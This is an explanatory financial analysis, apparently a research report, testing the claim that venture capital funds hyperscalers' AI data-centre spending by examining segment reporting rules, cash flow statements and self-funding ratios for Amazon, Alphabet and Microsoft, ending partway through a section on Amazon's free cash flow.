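# Is hyperscalers' AI spending subsidised by venture capital? Testing the claim with company filings

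## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Hyperscalers are companies that run very large data centres and rent out the computing power or use it themselves. Amazon, Alphabet (the parent company of Google) and Microsoft sell computing to other businesses through their cloud divisions, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Azure. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, builds on a similar scale but mainly for its own products. AI labs are companies whose main business is developing large AI models. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They rent much of their computing capacity, or compute, from the hyperscalers.

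The hyperscalers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres for AI. A common claim is that venture capital, which is money invested in the shares of private and usually young companies, sustains this spending and lets AI services sell for less than they cost. If that is right, the construction and the low prices could both end when investors lose patience.

### How the money moves

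Suppose someone pays $20 a month for a chatbot. The lab that makes it rents servers from a cloud company to run the chatbot's model (inference) and to build the next one (training). The cloud company spends what the lab pays it, along with cash from its other businesses, on data centres and the chips inside them, which come mostly from Nvidia. Other people use the model through a software firm's product, and that firm pays the lab for access.

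*Follow the Money* (Newton, 2026) traces these payments across the industry and separates money that enters the AI economy from money that only circulates inside it. New money comes from users' payments, venture capital, loans, and the advertising profits that Google spends on servers. Google's payments to Nvidia for chips add no new money. Some of the money circulates in a loop, an arrangement usually called circular financing. For example, part of Microsoft's investment of roughly $13 billion in OpenAI came as credits that OpenAI then spent on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service.

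Charles Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, put the four companies' capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The individual figures add up to that total: $78.7 billion for Amazon, $51.4 billion for Alphabet, $34.9 billion for Meta and, from Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*, $45.2 billion for Microsoft. Some of these figures include finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases, so the total depends slightly on whether leases are counted. The Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 (2026), in *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩*, put Microsoft's cash spending at $39.4 billion, and using that figure lowers the total to about $204 billion. The companies' forecasts for all of 2026 add up to between $720 billion and $740 billion.

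### The claim and the companies' answer

In *The AI Industry Is Losing*, the newsletter writer Ed Zitron argues that the hyperscalers' AI spending has mainly propped up OpenAI and Anthropic. Zitron says the hyperscalers get a small part of that spending back as revenue, and that even this revenue would not exist without huge "venture capital subsidies" to the labs. Zitron reports that OpenAI spent $17.2 billion on Azure in 2025, when its revenue was $13.04 billion. Zitron also estimates that the two labs supply at least 20% of cloud revenue at Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and at least half of the hyperscalers' backlog, the contracted revenue they have not yet earned. In *The AI Demand Bubble*, Zitron (2026) adds that the labs account for the vast majority of recent cloud growth, and that a good part of the money they spend came from the hyperscalers.

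A looser version of the claim circulates among people who use AI at work. *The Subsidy Problem*, an undated post on a personal blog, argues that "a mountain of venture and hyperscaler cash" covers the gap between what users pay and what it costs to serve them. As evidence, it compares about $25 billion of AI revenue in a year with more than $250 billion spent on infrastructure.

Executives answer that customers want more computing than the companies can supply. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026, "Customers are gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said that week, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Jassy's reply about where the cash will come from was "We can fund this plan."

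The two sides are partly addressing different questions. A lab that spends its investors' money on servers fills a data centre as quickly as any other customer, so Jassy and Hood could be right about the demand while Zitron is right about who pays for it. Checking this requires some accounting.

### Profit and cash in an invented company

A hypothetical company has two businesses, one selling advertising and the other renting out servers. In January it pays $90 million for servers that it expects to last six years. The figures below are in millions of dollars for that year and leave out tax and interest.

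| | Advertising | Computing | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from customers | 100 | 30 | 130 |
| Running costs | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Operating cash flow | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Operating income | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Capital expenditure | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Free cash flow | 40 | −70 | −30 |

The $90 million is capital expenditure, or capex, which is money spent on long-lived assets. Accountants spread it over the six years instead of charging it all against the first year's profit, and the yearly charge of $15 million is depreciation. Operating cash flow is what remains of customers' payments after running costs. Depreciation does not reduce it, because the cash left the company when it bought the servers. Free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, is -$30 million here.

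So the company makes an operating profit of $45 million and runs $30 million short of cash in the same year, and neither figure is misleading. If it buys no servers the next year and all else stays the same, its profit is again $45 million, but its free cash flow rises to $60 million. Alphabet also made a profit while its free cash flow was negative in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026) reported in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* that its operating income rose 30% in a quarter when it spent more on property and equipment than its operations brought in. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation against purchases of $51.4 billion, so much of the cost of those purchases will be recorded in later years.

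Depreciation also depends on an estimate of how long the servers will last. If the invented company assumed three years instead of six, the yearly charge would double. Its computing business would go from a $5 million profit to a $10 million loss, with no change in cash. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and networking equipment, and seven to forty years for data centres.

For the same reason, the ratio in *The Subsidy Problem* is weaker evidence than it looks. It compares one year's revenue with the full price of equipment that will last several years. The invented computing business takes in only 33 cents a year for each dollar of servers and still makes a profit. Ten cents would be too little, because depreciation alone comes to almost 17 cents a year over a six-year life. At ten cents, the equipment pays for itself only if revenue grows a good deal after the purchase, which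 the companies are betting on.

### Venture subsidy, cross-subsidy and debt

The invented company still needs $30 million, which it borrows from a bank. Outside capital is money that a company raises from lenders or investors instead of earning it from customers.

Now suppose $20 million of the computing revenue comes from a young AI lab. The lab took in $8 million from its own users during the year and raised $50 million from venture funds. At least $12 million of its computing bill must have come from the funds. If the lab spent its users' payments on salaries, the funds covered the whole $20 million.

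The company paid for its $90 million of servers from three sources. The bank lent $30 million, which the company must repay with interest however AI turns out. Another $40 million came from advertising. This is a cross-subsidy, in which profit from one line of business pays for investment in another, and the company's own shareholders carry the risk. The remaining $20 million came from computing customers, and between $12 million and $20 million of it began as venture capital, so venture money paid for between 13% and 22% of the servers. If the lab fails, its investors bear the loss and the company loses a customer. Calculating the venture-funded share requires the lab's accounts as well as the company's, because the company's accounts combine the lab's payment with receipts from all other customers.

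People who make the subsidy claim often fail to distinguish between these sources of funding. Zitron supports the claim by quoting a warning from the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, that hyperscalers' commitments are outpacing their earnings and free cash flow, "leading some to issue debt". This warning is about borrowing, not venture capital. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares in the third quarter of 2026. The notes are debt. The shares raised outside capital, but it was not venture capital because Alphabet is a listed company.

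A company can sell a service below cost without venture capital if its other businesses cover the loss. Meta is a clear case of this cross-subsidy. It told investors that Muse, its personal AI agent, takes a great deal of computing to run, and that it expects a more than tenfold gain in efficiency to make Muse profitable once revenue reaches scale. Until then, Meta's other revenue has to cover the cost. Advertising brought in $63.06 billion of the company's $64.60 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026).

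Newton's totals give a rough ceiling for venture capital's share of hyperscaler capex. From 2024 through 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together raised about $305 billion, while the five largest hyperscalers (the four above and Oracle) spent or planned to spend about $1,441 billion on capex. If the labs had passed on every dollar they raised, it would have covered about a fifth of that capex. The venture money they passed on was less than this, because they also pay staff and other suppliers, and part of what they raised came from hyperscalers. The ceiling leaves out venture investment in other AI start-ups, some of which also reaches the cloud companies. Newton thinks hyperscalers pay for capex mostly with free cash flow from their other businesses.

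### The documents

Companies listed in the United States file their accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator. The 10-K is the annual report, with audited accounts and long explanatory notes. The 10-Q is a shorter, unaudited report for each of the first three quarters of the financial year. Companies also announce their main results in a press release at about the same time, and most news coverage draws on the release. Microsoft's financial year begins in July, so it labels July to September 2026 the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

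A US company normally files an S-1 before it first sells shares to the public. The S-1 contains the prospectus, which includes audited accounts for past years, the main risks and the important contracts. Much of the writing about the labs relies on leaks because private companies that have not reached this stage publish none of these reports. According to Newton, for example, Anthropic's agreement to pay $1.25 billion a month for the output of a data centre in Memphis became public only through the S-1 that SpaceX filed for its own share sale. Anthropic's prospectus bears on the claim more directly than anything its suppliers file. OpenAI had put off its listing until 2027 when Newton wrote in July 2026.

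### Five statements to test

The claim breaks down into five statements. Each could be true while others are false.

| Statement | Where to look | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture money pays for capex | Cash flow statements in the hyperscalers' 10-Ks and 10-Qs, read with the labs' accounts | Much of the cash behind the purchases leads back to labs' investors | Other customers, other businesses, bonds and listed shares cover nearly all of it |
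| Cloud businesses lose money on AI | Segment notes in the same reports | Operating losses, or margins that shrink as AI depreciation grows | Profits after depreciation that hold up as AI grows |
| Cloud revenue depends on labs | Notes on revenue, backlog and large customers; purchase commitments in a lab's S-1 | One or two labs supply a large share of revenue or of its growth | Growth comes from many unrelated customers |
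| Labs pay with investors' money | Cash flow statement in a lab's S-1 | Computing bills exceed what the lab's customers pay | Customers' payments cover the bills and other running costs |
| AI services are sold below cost | Revenue and cost of revenue in a lab's S-1 | Serving customers costs more than they pay | Revenue exceeds the cost of serving them |

Read literally, the statement about capex is false, because venture funds invest in private companies, and Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are all listed. Venture capital could still fund capex indirectly, through the labs' spending on cloud services. The share of cloud revenue that comes from venture capital is the labs' share of that revenue multiplied by the share of their bills that investors cover. If the labs account for 20% of cloud revenue, which is Zitron's figure, and investors cover half their bills, a tenth of cloud revenue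 would be venture money. Cloud revenue is only one of the sources that pay for data centres.

The labs' share of a cloud business's revenue can differ widely from their share of its growth. If the business grows from $100 billion to $140 billion while the labs' part of it grows from $5 billion to $30 billion, the labs supply 21% of its revenue and 63% of its growth. Zitron's two estimates are therefore compatible, and the growth estimate is more useful for judging what would happen if the labs stopped spending.

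The filings are of limited help with this, because US accounting rules require a company to disclose a single customer only if it provides 10% or more of the company's total revenue. Amazon (2026) reported sales of $201.9 billion for the third quarter, of which AWS brought in $46.0 billion. A lab could pay AWS $20 billion in a quarter, more than two-fifths of the division's revenue, and still fall below the threshold.

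Segment accounts, which cover the parts of a company whose revenue and profit it must report separately, have a similar limit. Alphabet's Google Cloud segment is profitable, with operating income of $11.12 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). But the segment also sells storage, databases and office software, and Alphabet does not publish a separate profit for AI, so profits from other products could hide a loss on AI. Such a loss would be harder to hide as AI became a larger part of the segment.

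Whether prices are below cost depends on which costs are counted. Newton cites gross margins of between 33% and 44% for Anthropic and OpenAI. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, so the labs charge more than that direct cost on average. The same company can still lose billions once its other costs are included. These can include training new models, salaries and free users, depending on where the lab books them. Even when the average price exceeds the direct cost, a heavy user's flat monthly fee may pay for only a fraction of the computing they use.

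## What Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft report for each line of business

Amazon and Alphabet each publish a quarterly profit figure for their cloud business. Microsoft publishes none for Azure, although Azure brought in 36% of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. All three follow the same accounting rule, which requires companies to report their businesses in the groupings their managers use.

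### The segment rule

ASC 280, the Financial Accounting Standards Board's standard on segment reporting for US companies, defines an operating segment as a part of the company that has its own revenue and costs, for which separate figures exist, and whose results the top decision maker, usually the chief executive, regularly reviews when allocating money and staff. The company must report a segment separately if it makes up at least 10% of revenue, profit or assets, though it may merge segments that are economically similar.

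Segment reporting is meant to show investors the company as its managers see it. But managers decide which figures reach the chief executive, so a company partly chooses its own segments. A very large business can lack its own segment, as Azure does, if the chief executive assesses it together with other products. Auditors provide some check by examining the segment note in the annual report, and the regulator's staff can ask to see the reports the chief executive receives.

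Until recently, many companies reported each segment's revenue and profit but few of its expenses. In November 2023 the FASB issued an amendment, ASU 2023-07, which requires companies to also report the significant expenses that the decision maker regularly sees for each segment. It also extended most of the annual segment disclosures to quarterly reports. Alphabet first applied the amendment in its annual report for 2024.

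The amendment also depends on what the chief executive sees, so the three companies disclose quite different details. Amazon gives one figure for all of AWS's operating expenses, $83.1 billion in 2025. Alphabet divides Google Cloud's $44.8 billion of 2025 costs into $22.1 billion for employees and $22.7 billion for everything else, which includes servers, buildings and advertising. Microsoft separates the direct cost of what a segment sells from its research, sales and administrative expenses.

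Another standard, ASU 2024-03, will require companies to break down the main cost lines of their income statements into items such as employee pay, depreciation and purchases of inventory. It applies to financial years that begin after 15 December 2026, so Amazon and Alphabet will first use it in their annual reports for 2027, which come out in early 2028, and Microsoft in its report for the year ending June 2028. It will apply to their quarterly reports from the next financial year.

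The new breakdown covers each company as a whole, so it will not show depreciation for Google Cloud or Azure. It may still help a little with Alphabet, which records some depreciation under cost of revenue and some under research and development. The research and development portion would roughly show how much equipment Alphabet uses to develop products rather than serve customers.

### The latest quarter

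Companies also list their revenue by type of product or service. These lists don't include costs, so they show how fast a product is growing but not whether it makes money. The table below covers July to September 2026 and marks the products for which only revenue is available.

| Company | Line of business | Revenue ($ billions) | Operating income ($ billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | North America | 112.9 | 8.7 |
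| Amazon | International | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| Amazon | AWS | 46.0 | 17.8 |
| Amazon | Advertising (within the retail segments) | 19.6 | Revenue only |
| Alphabet | Google Services, after Alphabet-level costs | 96.3 | 31.5 |
| Alphabet | Search and other (within Google Services) | 63.4 | Revenue only |
| Alphabet | YouTube ads (within Google Services) | 11.2 | Revenue only |
| Alphabet | Google Cloud | 30.7 | 11.1 |
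| Alphabet | Other Bets | 0.4 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Agents and Infra | 76.8 | 40.6 |
| Microsoft | Azure (within Agents and Infra) | 33.2 | Revenue only |
| Microsoft | Devices and Consumer | 15.5 | 5.3 |

Amazon's segment figures come from its results release, and its advertising figure comes from Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). Alphabet's segment revenue comes from 凤凰网's *投资亏损86亿美元，谷歌母公司第三季度净利润下降25%、股价大跌10%* (2026), and its Search figure and Google Cloud profit come from Xinhua. YouTube's revenue and the Other Bets loss come from a Japanese investment blog, Lounge Toritaro's *Alphabet（GOOGL）2026年Q3決算【3階建て米国株シリーズ第5回決算】* (2026). Microsoft's figures come from 杨's *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (2026).

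Two of the profit figures are calculated by subtraction. The $5.3 billion for Devices and Consumer is Microsoft's total operating income minus that of Agents and Infra. The $31.5 billion for Google Services is Alphabet's total operating income minus that of Google Cloud and Other Bets. It is lower than the segment's own profit because it is also after central costs, which Alphabet lists separately.

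The three companies' cloud revenues are not quite comparable. Google Cloud includes Workspace, Google's office software, while Microsoft reports its own office software outside Azure. Ranking the three by revenue therefore slightly overstates the relative size of Google's cloud business.

### Amazon

Amazon divides its retail business by geography, into North America and International, and reports AWS as a worldwide segment. The retail segments also include advertising and Prime subscriptions. Advertising brought in $68.6 billion in 2025, but Amazon doesn't report its profit separately from that of the much larger business of selling goods. Readers therefore can't tell from the accounts whether advertising pays for Amazon's data centres, only whether the retail segments as a whole earn enough to do so.

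The fullest figures are in the annual report's segment note. Amazon's *Segment Information*, in the 2025 report, gives AWS sales of $128.7 billion and operating income of $45.6 billion. It also shows that the property and equipment Amazon added for AWS rose from $24.8 billion in 2023 to $96.5 billion in 2025, when it made up about two-thirds of the company's total. AWS's depreciation rose from $12.5 billion to $21.5 billion over the same period.

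With these figures, readers can compare what a cloud business earns with what its parent builds for it. Alphabet and Microsoft do not publish equivalents. Amazon's additions differ somewhat from the purchases in its cash flow statement because they include leased equipment and equipment it has received but not yet paid for.

AWS's revenue comes entirely from outside customers. When Amazon's shopping site uses the company's servers, AWS records no sale, so the retail business can't inflate AWS's revenue. Amazon instead allocates part of the server cost to its retail segments according to their usage. The rest stays with AWS, so the retail business can still affect AWS's profit.

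### Alphabet

Alphabet reports Google in two segments, Google Services and Google Cloud. It groups its smaller companies, such as the self-driving taxi business Waymo, as Other Bets. *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*, the segment note in Alphabet's annual report, lists 2025 operating income of $139.4 billion on revenue of $342.7 billion for Google Services, and operating income of $13.9 billion on revenue of $58.7 billion for Google Cloud.

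Within Google Services, Alphabet reports separate revenue for Search, YouTube ads, ads on other companies' sites, and a combined line for subscriptions, platforms and devices, but it gives only one profit figure for all of them. According to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*, the Search line also includes ads in Gmail, Google Maps and the Google Play store. The YouTube ads line leaves out YouTube TV and YouTube Premium, which Alphabet counts as subscriptions, so the regular tables don't show YouTube's total revenue.

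Alphabet does not report capital spending or depreciation by segment. It manages data centres centrally and charges the segments for using them. It also states that it does not evaluate segments using asset information. ASC 280 requires a company to publish a segment's assets only if the chief operating decision maker receives that figure, so Alphabet does not have to publish them.

Alphabet reports some costs outside its segments, in a line labelled "Alphabet-level activities". This line came to $16.8 billion in 2025, up from $10.5 billion in 2024. It includes the cost of developing general AI models, such as researchers' pay and the servers they use, along with philanthropy, severance pay, some fines and legal settlements, and shared finance and personnel costs. Alphabet does not disclose how much of the total is AI research. It says elsewhere in its annual report that this centralised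 research develops the frontier models "that serve our businesses", which include Search and the cloud.

### Microsoft's change of segments in 2026

Microsoft had three segments through June 2026. Productivity and Business Processes contained Office and LinkedIn, Intelligent Cloud contained Azure and server software, and More Personal Computing contained Windows, Xbox and search advertising. Microsoft regularly published Azure's growth rate without a dollar figure. For example, its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4* gives 43% growth for "Azure and other cloud services" but no revenue.

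Microsoft replaced the three segments with two in its *Form 8-K* (2026) of 2 September, a filing companies use to announce news between regular reports. Agents and Infra combines Azure with Microsoft 365 (the subscription version of Office), server software, business applications and consulting. Devices and Consumer contains Windows, Xbox and advertising. Microsoft split LinkedIn between them, putting recruitment and sales tools in Agents and Infra, and advertising and premium subscriptions in Devices and Consumer.

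Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said in the filing that AI was "blurring the boundaries between our products" and that the new segments reflect how Microsoft allocates resources, which is the justification ASC 280 requires. Outsiders would struggle to dispute it, because Nadella knows best how he runs the company.

Microsoft now reports Azure's revenue in dollars every quarter, and according to Bishop it first did so for the September 2026 quarter. The 8-K gives comparable figures back to July 2024. Microsoft narrowed its definition of Azure for these figures by moving the cloud version of GitHub (a service for programmers), a security product and some healthcare software to other lines.

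Azure's revenue in the year to June 2026 was $101.9 billion on the narrower definition. Kataria and Kyal (2026), in *Microsoft postQ*, had put it at $106.5 billion on the old one. The $4.6 billion difference comes from the change in definition, so comparing a new quarter with an old estimate understates Azure's growth. Microsoft had already changed its segments once in this period, and told investors on an earnings call that it had revised earlier figures to match a reorganisation announced in August 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). The latest revised figures are the safest for comparisons over several years.

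Microsoft still does not publish Azure's profit, as eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* (2026) pointed out after the announcement. The new segment can easily confuse readers about this. Haranas's comparison of cloud profits, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (2026), listed $40.6 billion beside Azure's name, then explained that the figure covers all of Agents and Infra. Azure's revenue for the quarter was only $33.2 billion, so the figure could not be its profit.

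### Whether Azure's profit is easier to infer

The new format makes Azure's revenue easier to follow but its profit harder to infer. An outsider can estimate the profit by guessing what the segment's other products earned and subtracting that from the segment's operating income. The estimate depends more on the guess when those products make up more of the segment.

The year to June 2026 is a good test because Microsoft reported its results in both formats. Intelligent Cloud had revenue of $137.8 billion, or $35.9 billion without Azure, and operating income of $57.0 billion. Agents and Infra had revenue of $268.1 billion, or $166.2 billion without Azure, and operating income of $136.4 billion. The next table shows the profit this implies for Azure under three assumptions about the other products' operating margin (operating income as a share of revenue). The percentages in brackets are Azure's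 implied margin.

| Assumed margin on the segment's other products | Azure's implied profit, using Intelligent Cloud | Azure's implied profit, using Agents and Infra |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $39.0 billion (38%) | $53.3 billion (52%) |
| 60% | $35.5 billion (35%) | $36.7 billion (36%) |
| 70% | $31.9 billion (31%) | $20.0 billion (20%) |

The other products differ between the two columns because Agents and Infra adds Microsoft 365 and much else, so the relevant comparison is the spread within each column. If the guess is wrong by ten percentage points, the estimate of Azure's profit changes by $3.6 billion in the old format and $16.6 billion in the new one.

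The old segment also lets us calculate a minimum profit for Azure without guessing at margins. Intelligent Cloud's other products had revenue of $35.9 billion and cannot have made more profit than that, so Azure must have made at least $21.1 billion of the segment's $57.0 billion profit. The same calculation with Agents and Infra shows only that Azure did not lose more than $29.8 billion. Both results depend on how Microsoft allocates costs.

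The new figures still make a loss at Azure very unlikely, at least as Microsoft assigns costs, but they are consistent with a wide range of profit margins. In the September 2026 quarter, Azure could have made a loss only if the rest of Agents and Infra had an operating margin above 93%. The old Productivity and Business Processes segment, mostly Office, had a margin of 60% in the year to June 2026.

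The new grouping also makes the rise in cloud costs look much smaller. Between the years to June 2025 and June 2026, direct costs grew from 38% to 42% of revenue in the old Intelligent Cloud segment, but only from 28% to 30% in the new Agents and Infra segment. Over the same period, the operating margin fell from 42.0% to 41.3% in the old segment and rose from 50.7% to 50.9% in the new one.

Microsoft also still publishes a gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure, Microsoft 365 for businesses and other cloud products. It fell from 68% in the June 2025 quarter to 65% a year later. Azure now brings in about half of Microsoft Cloud's revenue, so it strongly affects the margin. But gross margin excludes research and sales costs.

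### Where AI appears in the accounts

None of the three companies reports AI as a separate segment. Alphabet records consumer subscriptions to Google's AI plans under Google Services, AI chip rental and fees for business products under Google Cloud, and much of the cost of developing its models under Alphabet-level activities. Microsoft rents out computing for AI through Azure and counts revenue from Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, under Microsoft 365. Amazon sells access to AI models through Bedrock, a service within AWS.

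The companies release figures about AI mostly as highlights in announcements. Microsoft announced with its March 2026 results that its AI business had passed an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) of $37 billion, up 123% in a year. It didn't give costs or profit for that business, and the figure doesn't correspond to any line in the segment tables.

Amazon's figures for Bedrock are vaguer because they show growth without giving dollar amounts. The company reported that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier, and that it was processing nearly 17 times as many tokens, the small units of text that models read and write. Token volume is especially weak evidence about profit, because a price cut can raise usage while lowering the income from each token.

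The companies may have reasons to avoid reporting AI as a separate segment, but deciding what to include in it would also be difficult. When a business pays one price for Office with an AI assistant included, Microsoft would have to decide how much of the price is for AI. A search advertisement shown beside an AI-written answer raises the same problem. Any figure would depend heavily on these decisions.

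| Company | Profit it does not publish | Other figures missing from its segment accounts | Where its AI business appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Advertising, Prime subscriptions, each type of retail sale, Bedrock | Bedrock's revenue; most of AWS's costs by type | AWS, and the retail segments when they use AI themselves |
| Alphabet | Search, YouTube, subscriptions, individual cloud services | Property additions and depreciation by segment; the amount spent on shared AI research | Google Services, Google Cloud and Alphabet-level activities |
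| Microsoft | Azure, Microsoft 365, Xbox, LinkedIn | Property additions and depreciation by segment; LinkedIn's total revenue, since the 2026 change | Both segments, especially Azure and Microsoft 365 |

### How shared costs move profit between lines

A company that uses the same servers and models in several businesses has to divide the cost among those businesses. ASC 280 requires only that the method be reasonable, and there is usually more than one reasonable method.

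The invented company from the previous section made $40 million from advertising and $5 million from computing. If it also spends $13 million developing an AI model that both businesses use, it could keep the cost at head office, divide it by revenue, or divide it by server use, 80% of which comes from the computing business. The results, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

| Treatment of the model's cost | Advertising | Computing | Head office | Whole company |
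|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept at head office | 40 | 5 | −13 | 32 |
| Divided by revenue | 30 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Divided by server use | 37.4 | −5.4 | 0 | 32 |

The computing business shows a profit or a loss depending on how the company allocates costs, but the company's total profit stays the same. Cost allocation can therefore hide a cross-subsidy between two businesses or create the appearance of one. It doesn't change how much cash the company has for data centres.

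Alphabet divides most shared costs among its segments by usage, number of employees or revenue, but it records the cost of developing its general models at the Alphabet level. This makes both Google Cloud and Google Services look more profitable than they would if they paid for the models. If Alphabet had divided all its Alphabet-level costs between the two segments by revenue, Google Cloud's 2025 profit would have fallen from $13.9 billion to about $11.5 billion. If Google Cloud had paid all of these costs, it would have lost $2.9 billion.

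The second case is far too harsh, because Search uses the models too and the total includes fines and severance pay. Google Cloud's profit has also grown a great deal since then, reaching $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so shared research would now have to cost much more to push it into a loss.

Microsoft has charged some shared research to its cloud segment, Intelligent Cloud. The segment's operating expenses rose by $459 million in the March 2026 quarter compared with a year earlier, which Microsoft attributed mainly to research computing, AI staff and data for product development that "benefits the entire portfolio". To the extent that this work also helped Office and Windows, Intelligent Cloud's profit was lower than it would have been if the segments had shared the cost. Azure and Office now belong to the same segment, so moving a cost from one to the other no longer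 changes any segment's reported profit.

Amazon allocates all its operating costs to its segments, so the operating incomes of North America, International and AWS add up exactly to the company's total. AWS's profit is therefore calculated after deducting its share of Amazon's central costs, while Google Cloud's is calculated without deducting the cost of developing Google's general models. This makes Google Cloud's margin look higher relative to AWS's. The retail segments' use of Amazon's servers also varies with the season and with new services, so a busy shopping period can shift some server costs from AWS to retail even if the cloud business has not changed.

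## Where the cash for capital spending comes from

Moving a cost from one segment to another does not change a company's total cash, so it is easier to find out who pays for the data centres than which business makes a profit. Most of the answer is in the cash flow statement, which covers the whole company.

### Reading a cash flow statement

The cash flow statement has three parts. The operating part covers customers' payments and running costs. The investing part covers purchases of property, equipment, securities and other companies. The financing part covers loans, share sales, debt repayments, dividends and buybacks (a company's purchases of its own shares). A company's spending has to come from its operations, its lenders and shareholders, or its reserves, so readers can rearrange the statement as a list of sources and uses of cash.

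Companies usually start with net income and adjust it for non-cash items. The table shows this adjustment for Alphabet in the third quarter of 2026, using figures Rijo took from the company's results. The "other" line and the last line are calculated by subtraction.

| Alphabet, July to September 2026 | $ billions |
|---|---|
| Net income | 26.5 |
| Depreciation | 8.4 |
| Pay in the form of shares | 8.6 |
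| Losses on shareholdings in other companies | 9.0 |
| Other items that moved no cash | 7.2 |
| Cash absorbed by inventory, unpaid bills and similar items | −17.4 |
| **Operating cash flow** | **42.3** |
| Purchases of property and equipment | −51.4 |
| **Free cash flow** | **−9.1** |
| Notes sold | 28.7 |
| New shares sold | 12.4 |
| **Left for other uses and reserves** | **32.0** |

The losses on shareholdings lowered Alphabet's profit without taking cash out of the company, so the cash flow statement adds them back. By contrast, Amazon's net income of $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of pre-tax gains, which Amazon (2026) attributed mainly to its stake in the AI lab Anthropic. These gains don't give Amazon cash to spend on servers unless it sells some of the stake.

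Free cash flow also leaves out a company's investments in other businesses. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*), and none of this reduces its free cash flow.

### The self-funding ratio

The self-funding ratio is operating cash flow divided by the sum of capex and assets acquired under finance leases. If the ratio is below 1, the company's operations don't generate enough cash to cover its investment, so it needs reserves or outside capital.

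The calculation includes finance leases because they are close to buying on credit. The company gets the equipment and takes on a debt, but pays no cash on the first day. Later repayments appear in the financing part of the cash flow statement, so the equipment never counts as a cash purchase. The invented company from the first section had operating cash flow of $60 million and bought $90 million of servers, a ratio of 0.67. If it had acquired the servers under a finance lease, its free cash flow that year would have been $60 million instead of −$30 million, but the ratio would still have been 0.67.

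The next table uses only cash purchases, so each ratio is slightly too high. Microsoft's figures cover the first nine months of its financial year, July to March.

| Company | Period | Operating cash flow ($ billions) | Cash purchases ($ billions) | Ratio before leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 1.09 |
| Amazon | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | 0.80 |
| Alphabet | 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 1.80 |
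| Alphabet | Year to September 2026 | 179.5 | 159.8 | 1.12 |
| Microsoft | July 2024 to March 2025 | 93.5 | 47.5 | 1.97 |
| Microsoft | July 2025 to March 2026 | 127.5 | 80.1 | 1.59 |

Amazon's purchases are its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow, from its *AMZN Q4 2025 Earnings Release* and its latest results. Alphabet's annual figures combine the quarterly and nine-month figures in Rijo's article. Microsoft's figures come from its *Earnings Release FY26 Q3*.

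All three ratios fell, but only Amazon's fell below 1. Microsoft's has probably fallen further since March. Thurrott's *Microsoft Earnings Up 18 Percent to $90 Billion* (2026) put Microsoft's AI infrastructure spending at $41 billion in the June quarter, up 71% from a year earlier. Even so, Fitzgerald lists Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, but not Microsoft, as having negative free cash flow in the September quarter.

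Fitzgerald also calculates that the four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier. As a group, they took in more from their operations than they spent on property and equipment, but Amazon can't use Microsoft's surplus to cover its own spending.

### Which capex figure to use

Adding finance leases makes little difference to Amazon's ratio for 2025. Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* list $2.9 billion of property acquired this way, which lowers the ratio from 1.09 to 1.06. The effect may be larger in 2026. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), an article on Amazon's earnings call, gives third-quarter capex of $75.9 billion, while Fitzgerald's figure, which includes finance leases, is $78.7 billion. If the difference were $2.8 billion in every quarter, Amazon's latest ratio would be 0.76 instead of 0.80.

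The choice matters more for Microsoft, whose headline capex for the September quarter was 15% higher than its cash spending. If the same proportion applied to the nine months to March, Microsoft's ratio would drop from 1.59 to about 1.39. Comparisons between companies are consistent only if the figures all include leases or all exclude them. Subtracting headline capex that includes leases from operating cash flow also produces a different figure from the free cash flow that companies publish.

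Capex also pays for things other than AI. Amazon's plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026 includes robots and satellites, according to ABC News' *Amazon's 3Q results miss analysts' estimates* (2026). Amazon raised the plan from $200 billion mainly because memory chips had become more expensive, so part of the increase buys no additional computing.

### Why free cash flow turned negative in 2026

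Amazon's free cash flow was $11.2 billion in 2025. It fell to $1.2 billion in the twelve months to March (Amazon, 2026), −$7.6 billion in the twelve months to June, and −$42.4 billion in the twelve months to September.

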